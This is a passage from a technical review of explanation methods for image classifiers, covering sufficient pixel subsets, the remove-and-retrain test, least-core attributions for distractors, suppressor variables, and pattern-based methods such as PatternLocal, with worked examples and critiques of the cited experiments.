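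Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network barely overlapped. When the target was the class probability, 12.7% of the pixels selected for either network were selected for both. Masks from repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 60%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence. They may be right, but every run started from the same blank mask, so runs on one network could agree even if many other sets of pixels were also sufficient. Showing each network the pixels selected for the other would test their conclusion more directly.

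The masks also depend on the filling, since a blurred image of a dog keeps the dog's colours and rough outline, and a flipped image still shows a dog. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the selected pixels are sufficient together with the composite, which is a weaker claim than saying they are sufficient alone.

### Confident answers from pixels that look like noise

A sufficient set doesn't have to make sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. Their algorithm tries masking each remaining pixel with the average value, removes the pixel whose masking lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats. This would take too long on the larger pictures of ImageNet, so for those they used gradients to rank the pixels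 and removed many at a time.

On average, the CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 5% of the pixels, about 50 out of 1,024, to classify a picture with 99% confidence. An ImageNet network needed 9.1% to reach 90% confidence. Most of these pixels looked like scattered specks. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

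They then trained new networks from scratch on pictures with 95% of the pixels masked, and evaluated them on test pictures masked in the same way. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly.

| Network | Full pictures | 5% of pixels, chosen by the algorithm | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
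| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full pictures. Four people who saw only 5% of the pixels in 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on the full pictures.

Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels reflect real regularities in the data, since a network that had memorised noise would fail on new pictures. If so, the pixels are relevant, because as a group they carry information that the network can use, even though people can't see how. At worst they are shortcuts, which would stop working on pictures from another source.

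The retraining experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the choice of pixels may carry information. The algorithm selected them using a network that was given the whole picture and was about 95% accurate. If it tends to keep pixels in one arrangement for ships and another for frogs, a new network could learn the class from the arrangement. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted the same colour, would show how much this contributes. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the new networks were trained on thousands of labelled masked pictures, while the participants were shown none.

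Some evidence suggests that the sets are specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those sets. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns can support the same answers, which fits the redundancy in photographs.

The location of the pixels also needs to be interpreted with caution. On ImageNet they clustered near the borders, tracing the plate and table for a pizza and including bamboo for a giant panda. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster algorithm they used on ImageNet also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original algorithm did not. They attribute this difference to there being several equally valid sufficient sets. The bamboo may therefore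 be enough for the network to predict "panda" when everything else is masked, even though the panda itself would also have been enough.

The sets still seem to reflect something about how reliable a network is. They were smaller for pictures that a network got wrong, even though its confidence on those pictures was lower. Averaging several networks enlarged the sets and raised accuracy. Dropping random pixels during training and testing also enlarged them. It raised one network's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by 1.5 points.

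### What fills the gap

Sufficient sets depend on the baseline, just as attributions do. Suppose a network uses a patch of clear blue sky to recognise an aeroplane. Painting the patch grey lowers the score. Blurring it changes almost nothing, because clear sky has no detail to lose. An inpainting program, which generates plausible content to match the surroundings, will probably restore the sky. So the patch matters under a grey baseline but not under the other two.

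Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, avoid inpainting because it makes the mask ambiguous. If the mask leaves out a car, the network may not need the car, or the inpainting program may always add one when there is a traffic light. They use random noise instead, although the resulting pictures look nothing like photographs. They also mask wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at different positions and scales, rather than pixels, so the explanation is a simplified, cartoon-like version of the picture.

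Filling in missing parts with unrealistic values raises the same problem as interventional Shapley values. As *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out, the network's output may change because the input is unlike the training data rather than because the missing part was important. This makes it hard to compare heat maps by deleting the pixels they highlight.

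### Removing and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each heat map method, they remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on masked pictures, a fall in accuracy probably means the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones don't. They train five times for each method and share of pixels removed, to allow for chance. On artificial data where the informative features were known, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the procedure began to remove those features.

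In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, accuracy did not drop for integrated gradients and two other methods until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Their maps may have been poor, but Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not drop until every copy of some redundant information is removed. The test would then underrate maps with scattered high scores the most, because each removed pixel leaves neighbours with nearly the same value. Smoothing the map of another method did improve its result, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. It finds the same bias in ROAD, the test without retraining that Trędowicz and colleagues used for their 10% comparison.

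A more basic objection is that retraining changes the network. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the data set more than it measures the original model. Suppose every greyhound picture in a data set has one dog on each side, and the original network uses only the dog on the left. A correct heat map highlights that dog. If we remove it from every picture and retrain, the new network learns to use the dog on the right and does just as well, so the correct map fails the test. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that the rest of the picture lacks, which makes it a poor test of what a given network uses.

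### Parts that help alone and hurt in the full picture

A part can also have opposite effects in different surroundings. Take a picture with two object patches and one other patch, the distractor:

| Object patches visible | Score without distractor | Score with distractor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The distractor lowers the score of the full picture, yet its Shapley value is (1 + 0 − 0.5)/3, or about +0.17, because the average counts all three rows equally. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a region $D$ a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the picture lowers the score of the class being explained by at least some positive amount $\gamma$. The network's answer can still be correct when the picture contains a distractor.

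As an alternative to Shapley values, they propose the least core, another idea from cooperative game theory. It also divides the full score among the parts. For every set $S$, it compares the score $v(S)$ that the set achieves alone with the total credit $x(S)$ that its members receive, and it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(S) \geq v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S, \qquad x(N) = v(N)$$

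$N$ is the set of all parts. In the example, the distractor scores 1 alone, so its credit must be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The two object patches score 4 without it, so they must receive at least $4 - \varepsilon$ of the total 3.5, which leaves at most $\varepsilon - 0.5$ for the distractor. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75, and at that value the distractor gets exactly 0.25, which is more than its Shapley value.

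The least core does better if the distractor stays helpful for longer. If it added +1 with one object patch visible instead of 0, its Shapley value would rise to 0.5, while the least core would still give it 0.25. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general bound for distractors whose average effect never rises as more of the picture appears. If $\phi_D$ is the Shapley value of $D$ as a single player and $\varepsilon^*$ is the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, then

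$$\phi_D - x(D) \geq \phi_D - \Delta_D - \varepsilon^*$$

where $\Delta_D$ is the distractor's effect on the full picture. By the same argument as in the example, $\varepsilon^*$ is at least half the difference between the distractor's effect alone and its effect on the full picture. The bound can therefore guarantee a gap only when the Shapley value is above the midpoint of those two effects, which means that the harm has to appear late. If the effect declines in a straight line as the visible part of the picture grows, the bound guarantees nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their pictures as nearly linear, although they plot it against the strength of the visible evidence and not its size. The case for the least core therefore rests mainly on their measurements.

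In a controlled experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of cat pictures and no bird pictures. They then selected cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when little evidence was visible and lowered it when much was visible. For a ResNet-50, Shapley values assigned each marker patch an average credit of 0.220, compared with 0.041 for the least core. For a vision transformer, the averages were 0.419 and −0.221. But averages that give more weight to nearly complete pictures also assigned the marker less credit than Shapley values did. The researchers tried two families of such averages on each network, and at the heaviest weighting, three of the four results were below the least core's.

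For natural distractors, they used Salient ImageNet, a collection of images in which people have marked whether visual features belong to the main object. They divided each image into 49 patches and kept regions outside the object that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. This left 354 regions for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. Control regions affected the score but did not switch from helping to hurting.

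| Network | Regions | Mean Shapley credit | Mean least-core credit | Shapley higher in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer | Distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer | Controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one image of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the rest of the image lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least core value was 0.85.

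The difference between distractors and controls is clear, but the least core still gave distractors positive credit on average, so a viewer would see the fire as evidence for "stove" on either map. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the regions are also a selected group. The selection tested sampled contexts, although their definition refers to the full picture. Someone who already suspects a region can measure its harm directly by running the network on the picture with and without it, subject to the usual doubts about what fills the gap.

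The theorem depends on the constraint for the complete picture without the distractor, but the researchers almost certainly never sampled that constraint in their experiments, because they built each set by including each patch with probability one half.

The least core can also have many solutions. In the three-patch example, the distractor always gets 0.25, but the two object patches can split 3.25 in any way that gives each at least 0.25. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026), compares methods on a game with four useful players and two identical distractors. Shapley values gave each distractor +3. A standard solver returned a least-core solution that gave them +5 and −25. Choosing the least-core solution with the smallest sum of squares gave both −10, but it also gave each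 useful player 17.5, even though their contributions differed. The nucleolus, which also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, gave both distractors −10 and ranked the useful players correctly.

The Salient ImageNet experiment used the smallest-squares rule with sampled constraints. Kera and colleagues found that sampling makes distractors harder to identify. When every set was included, the rule separated distractors from other players perfectly, with an average precision of 1. With 10% of the sets, average precision fell to 0.879 for distractors but was still 0.983 for useful players. Those games had 10 or 14 players, so a program could check every set, but a picture with 49 patches has about 560 trillion sets.

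## Pixels that say nothing about the class but help the model

The wall in the dog and cat pictures is a suppressor, meaning that it isn't informative about the class by itself but helps a network correct for the lighting. Most attribution methods give suppressors a nonzero score.

### How an uninformative feature gets full weight

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two features. The first mixes a signal $s$ with a disturbance $d$, and the second contains only the disturbance:

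$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The task is to predict $s$, which is independent of $d$. $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $s$, but $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$ exactly, so the best model gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of −1. If we judged importance by the size of the weights, $x_2$ would look as important as $x_1$.

Let $s$ and $d$ be normally distributed with mean 0, with a variance of 1 for $s$ and 4 for $d$. The variance of $x_1$ is 5, of which the signal contributes 1. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/5$, which explains 20% of the variance of $s$. Adding $x_2$, which explains none of it alone, raises this to 100%.

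For example, $x_1$ could be the brightness of the fur and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall, both measured from their averages. In a room where the light adds 3 to both, a pale coat ($s = 1$) has brightness 4 and a dark coat ($s = -1$) has brightness 2. Both coats look pale until the model subtracts the wall's brightness of 3. If the wall reflected only a third of the light, so that $x_2 = d/3$, the best model would be $x_1 - 3x_2$, and the wall's weight would be three times the fur's in magnitude.

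*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject as possible suppressors in photographs. A watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one class is a shortcut instead, because it carries information about the class.

Martin and Haufe give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose $G$ for signs of diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading follows

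$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat that morning. Intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25. For a reading of 130, these figures imply the following probabilities:

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
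|---|---|
| Unknown | 18% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 60 | 21% |
| 90 | 0.2% |

A large breakfast explains the high glucose reading, which makes diabetes less likely. For the patient who ate 90, learning about breakfast before the glucose reading doesn't change the probability of diabetes, but learning about it afterward lowers the probability from about 18% to 0.2%. The Shapley value of breakfast is the average of these two changes, about −9 percentage points. Martin and Haufe likewise found negative values for large breakfasts in simulated patients. A reader could take these values to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

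### Filters and patterns

In 2014 Haufe and several other neuroimaging researchers proposed a correction for linear models, which Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe and test. The weights $w$ of a linear model are a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. The pattern $a$ is how that signal appears in the data. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the features, $\Sigma$, gives the pattern, up to a scaling factor:

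$$a \propto \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. Here the output is $s$, which is independent of the suppressor $x_2$, so the entry for $x_2$ is zero even though its weight is nonzero.

If the two features had the same variances but were independent, $\Sigma$ would have 5 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same filter would then give the pattern (5, −4), so both features would be related to the output. The weights (1, −1) can therefore remove noise in one data set and combine two separate pieces of evidence in another. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple linear model without knowing how its features are related.

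### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that a method gives a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They regard this property as necessary but not sufficient for the intended uses of heat maps.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, checked a range of methods against the property. They worked out what each method returns for the best possible classifier on a two-class problem with two features, where only the first feature depends on the class and the noise in the two features is correlated.

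| The suppressor gets a score | The suppressor gets zero |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, LIME | Pattern |
| Shapley values of the output, interventional or conditional | Shapley values of one measure of explained variance |
| Permutation importance: the loss in accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled | M-plots: the average output among cases that share a value of the feature |
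| Partial dependence: the average output when a feature is set to a given value | FIRM: how much that average varies from one value to another |
| Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the decision | |

Haufe and colleagues add layer-wise relevance propagation to the left column. The methods in the right column all use the data to relate one feature at a time to the output or the target.

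Stefan Haufe co-authored all the papers cited here in favour of the property, so it is useful that the algebra for these results is short enough to check by hand. One printed formula is wrong. For a linear model, integrated gradients give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, not the difference of squares in the paper. The conclusion still holds, because this score is also non-zero for a suppressor whose value differs from the baseline.

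Shapley values depend on the value function, the quantity that the method divides among the features. In the example with variances 1 and 4, the model outputs −1 when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The first two rows below divide that output, and the last two divide the variance that the model explains across all cases.

| Value function | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output, interventional | 2 | −3 |
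| Output, conditional | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Explained variance, with a new model for each set of features | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Explained variance, keeping the full model's weights | 1 | 0 |

The last version satisfies the property because it multiplies each feature's standardised weight by that feature's correlation with the target, which is zero for a suppressor. But this ignores what the suppressor contributes, and so treats $x_1$ as explaining all the variance by itself, when it explains 20%.

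Tests that delete features don't expose this problem. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 4, and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 5, so the two features appear almost equally important. Retraining the model without $x_2$ doesn't expose the problem either, because the new model explains 20% of the variance instead of 100%. A heat map that marks the suppressor will therefore pass both deletion tests and remove-and-retrain.

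The property also has a weakness, because it only distinguishes features that have some association with the target from features that have none. Suppose the second feature contains a little of the signal, so that $x_2 = d + 0.1s$. That feature alone now explains 0.25% of the variance of $s$. The best weights are still equal and opposite, so the gradient still rates the two features as equally important, but this no longer violates the property. The pattern is more useful here, because it becomes proportional to (1, 0.1). Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and that the correct score is unclear when they aren't.

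### Whether marking a suppressor is a mistake

One defence of the methods in the left column is that the model does use the suppressor. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output, so a faithful account of the model has to include $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues reply that people want more from an explanation than a list of the inputs a model reads. In an example from Wilming, Budding and colleagues, a marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, though the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, a regulator who sees an importance score for a protected attribute in a hiring program can't tell whether the program favours one group or corrects for a difference unrelated to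 job performance.

They also question whether "uses" is the right word. In the two-feature example, the output equals $s$ and so is independent of $x_2$. Turning up the lamp in the room brightens both the fur and the wall, and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits the wall in the image file and leaves the fur alone. The model reads the wall to make its output independent of the lighting.

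But that independence holds only while the fur and the wall share the same light. Suppose that in new pictures a separate lamp lights the wall, adding a disturbance $d'$ with the same variance as $d$. The output becomes $s + d - d'$, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 8. Using $x_1$ alone would have given an error of only 4. An engineer who had seen only the pattern (1, 0) would not have known that the model depended on the wall.

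This objection holds for readers who want to know what could break the model, but not for those who want to learn about the disease or the animal. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this, saying that different users need different kinds of explanation and that no current method serves them all. A map of what the model uses is correct to give suppressors a score, but it is a mistake to read that score as evidence about the class.

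### Why data alone can't identify a suppressor

The other objection is that the property applies to each feature separately. When the label is the product of two coin tosses, it therefore requires a score of zero for both tosses, even though together they determine the label.

If a method credited features that become informative once others are known, it would credit both the factors and the suppressor. The suppressor $x_2$ is independent of $s$, but it determines $s$ once $x_1$ is known.

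Two stories can even produce exactly the same data. In the first, a camera has a switch that turns half of its pictures into negatives at random, and it stores the setting $X_2$ with each picture, +1 for normal and −1 for negative. The label $Y$ is +1 for a white animal and −1 for a black one. The animal's colour in the file is then $X_1 = Y X_2$. In the second story, someone colours two squares black or white at random and labels the card by whether they match, so $Y = X_1 X_2$. Both stories give the same four combinations, each a quarter of the time:

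| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the first story, $X_2$ is a suppressor, because it only helps to undo the camera's effect. In the second, it is half of what determines the label. The two stories differ in what causes what, but no statistic can distinguish them, however large the data set, and neither can a model trained on it.

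Martin and Haufe build this causal knowledge into Shapley values with a method they call cc-Shapley, for "causal context". Ordinary conditional Shapley values treat the features that are already known, the set $S$, as observed. In cc-Shapley, we still observe the feature $X_j$, but we imagine setting the features in $S$ from outside, written do($S$):

$$I_{\text{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S)]$$

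The method then averages these changes over all sets $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. It doesn't set $X_j$ itself by hand because the label often causes the features, as an animal causes the pixels in its image. In those cases, setting any feature by hand would give no information about the label, so every score would be zero.

In the camera story, painting the animal's pixels by hand breaks their connection with the real animal, so the switch provides no information about $Y$ and gets a score of zero. But if we set the switch by hand, the camera still either makes the picture a negative or leaves it as it is, and the colour in the file reveals the animal, so $X_1$ gets a score of $Y/2$. In the story of the squares, both features get $Y/2$.

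In the glucose example, breakfast gets a score of zero, as intended. For the patient who ate 90, the glucose reading gets about −6 percentage points, but the probability of diabetes fell by about 15 points, from 15% to 0.2%. By removing the misleading credit, the method loses one of the main attractions of Shapley values, which is that the scores add up to the change they are supposed to explain.

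Martin and Haufe prove that their cc-Shapley scores are zero for any feature that has no open causal path to the label. This matches the statistical association property only if every independence in the data comes from the lack of such a path. The product example is an exception because each square is a cause of the label but is independent of it. cc-Shapley can give the squares nonzero scores only because it departs from the original property.

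cc-Shapley made sensible corrections in small tests. In simulated patients, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, because the calculation also accounted for glucose and average blood sugar, which both depend on body mass index and on diabetes. cc-Shapley removed this reversal. In data on proteins in cells, it also brought some proteins' scores closer to their one-at-a-time associations with the target. This is weaker evidence, because Martin and Haufe argue that one-at-a-time importance is not enough, and the protein data have no known right answer.

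To use cc-Shapley, we need to know the causal graph (which variables affect which) and assume there are no hidden common causes. We also have to fit two models for every feature and every set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. Images pose a more basic difficulty, because the variables in a causal graph must have a fixed meaning and pixels don't have one. The pixel in row 40, column 90 may be fur in one photograph and wall in the next. Martin and Haufe did not apply the method to images.

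### Finding tetrominoes in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a set of test images to measure how often heat maps mark irrelevant pixels. Each grey image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris, mixed with a background:

$$\text{image} = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

Larger values of $\alpha$ make the shape stand out more. There are four tasks, with 40,000 images for each task and type of background:

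- **Linear**: one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative**: the positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
- **Rigid**: the T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR**: both shapes are present, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they agree.

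The white noise background gives every pixel an independent random value. For the correlated background, Clark and colleagues blur this noise, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. A pixel just outside the shape is then a suppressor, because it helps a network estimate the noise underneath the shape. The third background consists of photographs.

The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they did make use of the blurred noise:

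| Task and classifier | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear task, linear model | 89.7% at α = 0.03 | 100% at α = 0.02 |
| Rigid task, fully connected network | 88.9% at α = 0.575 | 99.5% at α = 0.375 |

In both rows, the classifier was more accurate with the correlated noise even though the shape was fainter. This is probably because it could predict the blurred noise from the surrounding pixels and subtract it.

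Clark and colleagues then compared the heat maps from sixteen attribution methods with the true positions of the shapes. Their first main measure, earth mover's distance, measures how much of the map's importance would have to move, and how far, to lie on the shape. They rescale it so that 1 is a perfect score. The second, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total importance that falls on the shape. Neither penalises a map much for marking only part of the shape, because a network may need only part of it.

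For comparison, they included four "heat maps" that didn't use the network: random numbers, the image itself and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks. It responds to abrupt changes in brightness, which occur at the edges of a tetromino but not in blurred noise. The filter would have returned the same picture for an untrained network, so its success shows only that the shapes were easy to find. Clark and colleagues also advise caution about the rigid task because the classifiers needed a large $\alpha$ there, which made the shapes unusually conspicuous.

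Most attribution methods did worse on correlated noise than on white noise, and the difference was clearest on the rigid task. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. On most tasks, however, $\alpha$ changed along with the background, so the fainter shapes could also be responsible. Gjølbye and colleagues later removed this complication by fixing $\alpha$ at 0.2 on the XOR task and gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. Every method they compared got worse, except the one they had designed to handle suppressors.

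The benchmark's ground truth has two limitations. Like the test pictures of Domeniconi and colleagues, it counts every mark on the background as an error, even where the network uses the background to remove noise. And on the XOR task it doesn't follow the statistical association property, although Clark and colleagues say that it does. Each shape is lighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half, so no pixel is informative alone. A method that strictly satisfied the property would return a blank map and fail. It is sensible to count the shapes as important, but this requires knowing how the images were made.

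### Patterns for deep networks

In 2018 Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others extended the idea of filter and pattern to deep networks in two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both estimate a pattern for every neuron from the training data by measuring how the neuron's inputs vary with its output. PatternNet works backwards from the network's output, using these patterns in place of the weights, to produce a picture of the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern to show how much that part of the signal contributed. In the two-feature example this gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0), or (1, 0), so the suppressor is assigned no contribution.

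In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, both methods did well on the linear task and were the best on XOR, though the XOR comparison left out convolutional networks because of problems training them. Both did worse on the rigid task, probably because a pattern summarises the whole training set and so blends the many positions and orientations in which the T can appear.

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes a separate pattern for each picture. It has four steps:

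1. Simplify the picture $x_\star$, for example by dividing it into superpixels, or leave it as pixels.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around $x_\star$, using LIME or a similar method. Its weights $w$ are the local filter.
3. Apply these weights to the training pictures, simplified in the same way, to get an output $\tilde{y}$ for each one. Give the pictures most similar to $x_\star$ the most influence on the next step.
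4. Measure how each feature varies with $\tilde{y}$ across the weighted pictures. This is the local pattern.

With the standard form of regularisation, the score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}_\star(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}_\star(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

where the star means that similar pictures count more, and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few of them. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde{y}$ and not the true label because the label would give an explanation of the task and not of the network.

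They illustrate the method with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1,\ 1,\ 2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest score.

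According to their proof, PatternLocal gives $x_3$ exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance from $x_\star$. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole data set, when the method calls for those of the weighted neighbourhood. If the data are normal with covariance $\Sigma$ and the weighting is a bell curve of width $\tau$, the covariance in the neighbourhood is

$$\Big(\Sigma^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1}$$

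where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a very wide weighting, this is close to $\Sigma$, and the proof holds. For a narrow one, it approaches $\tau^2 I$, and multiplying the weights by a multiple of the identity only rescales them, so the correction disappears. With a variance of 1 for $s_1$ and $s_2$ and 4 for $d$, the scores at the same point compare as follows:

| Width of the weighting | Size of the suppressor's score relative to that of $x_1$ |
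|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| Whole data set | 0 |

At a width of 1, the standard deviation of the signals, the suppressor still has the largest score. Gjølbye and colleagues did reduce its score almost to zero in a simulation with 2,500 cases, as we would expect with a wide weighting. A wide weighting does no harm here because the noise affects all cases in the same way. Where the noise differs between kinds of picture, a wide weighting would mix those kinds together, so PatternLocal has to balance removing suppressors against describing the neighbourhood of one picture.

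On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, though the edge filters matched or beat it on the rigid task with correlated noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the true shapes on separate validation images. This favored PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real network couldn't tune the settings this way, because they wouldn't have the true shapes.

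They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the task was to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The two measures below are the distance from the importance to the lesions and the share of importance outside them. Both are errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
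|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was slightly better than LIME but worse than integrated gradients and even the edge filter. It had the smallest distance only when the researchers kept just the highest scores, an approach they consider more realistic because people look mainly at the brightest regions. Even then, 83% of the importance it assigned fell outside the lesions, partly because the superpixels didn't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated gradients put a smaller share outside on average, but their results varied greatly from scan to scan.

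PatternLocal needs training images that resemble the one it explains, and they must be aligned because it compares the same position across all of them. Brain scans in a standard view meet this condition reasonably well. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method may fail on ordinary photographs, where a dog's muzzle can be anywhere in the frame.

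## Why gradients mark irrelevant parts of an image

Suppressors help the network, but gradients also give high scores to uninformative pixels that don't help it with the current image. This is partly because the training data leave most of the gradient undetermined, and partly because a network responds to evidence in every location where such evidence appeared during training, regardless of where it is in the current image.

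### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose a model has two inputs and $x_2$ is 0 in every example. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ agree on all the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). More data of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them. If we train a linear model by gradient descent, each update to the weight of $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0, so the weight keeps its random initial value.

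Many combinations of pixels in photographs are nearly constant, even though few individual pixels are. If two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, the functions $x_1$ and $51x_1 - 50x_2$ agree on every picture. The second function has the gradient (51, −50), so its gradient map has very large values at both pixels, even though they lie in a smooth patch. In the data, these pixels only brighten or darken together, and when they do, both functions change at the same rate.

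More generally, natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The directions in which a picture can change slightly and still look natural make up the tangent space at that picture. Two functions that agree everywhere on the surface have the same slope in tangent directions, but their slopes in all other directions can differ by any amount.

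*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of an attribution lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of the part inside it by the length of the whole. A score of 1 means the attribution is entirely inside. The gradient (51, −50) would score about 0.01. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the surface and $d$ is the number of pixels.

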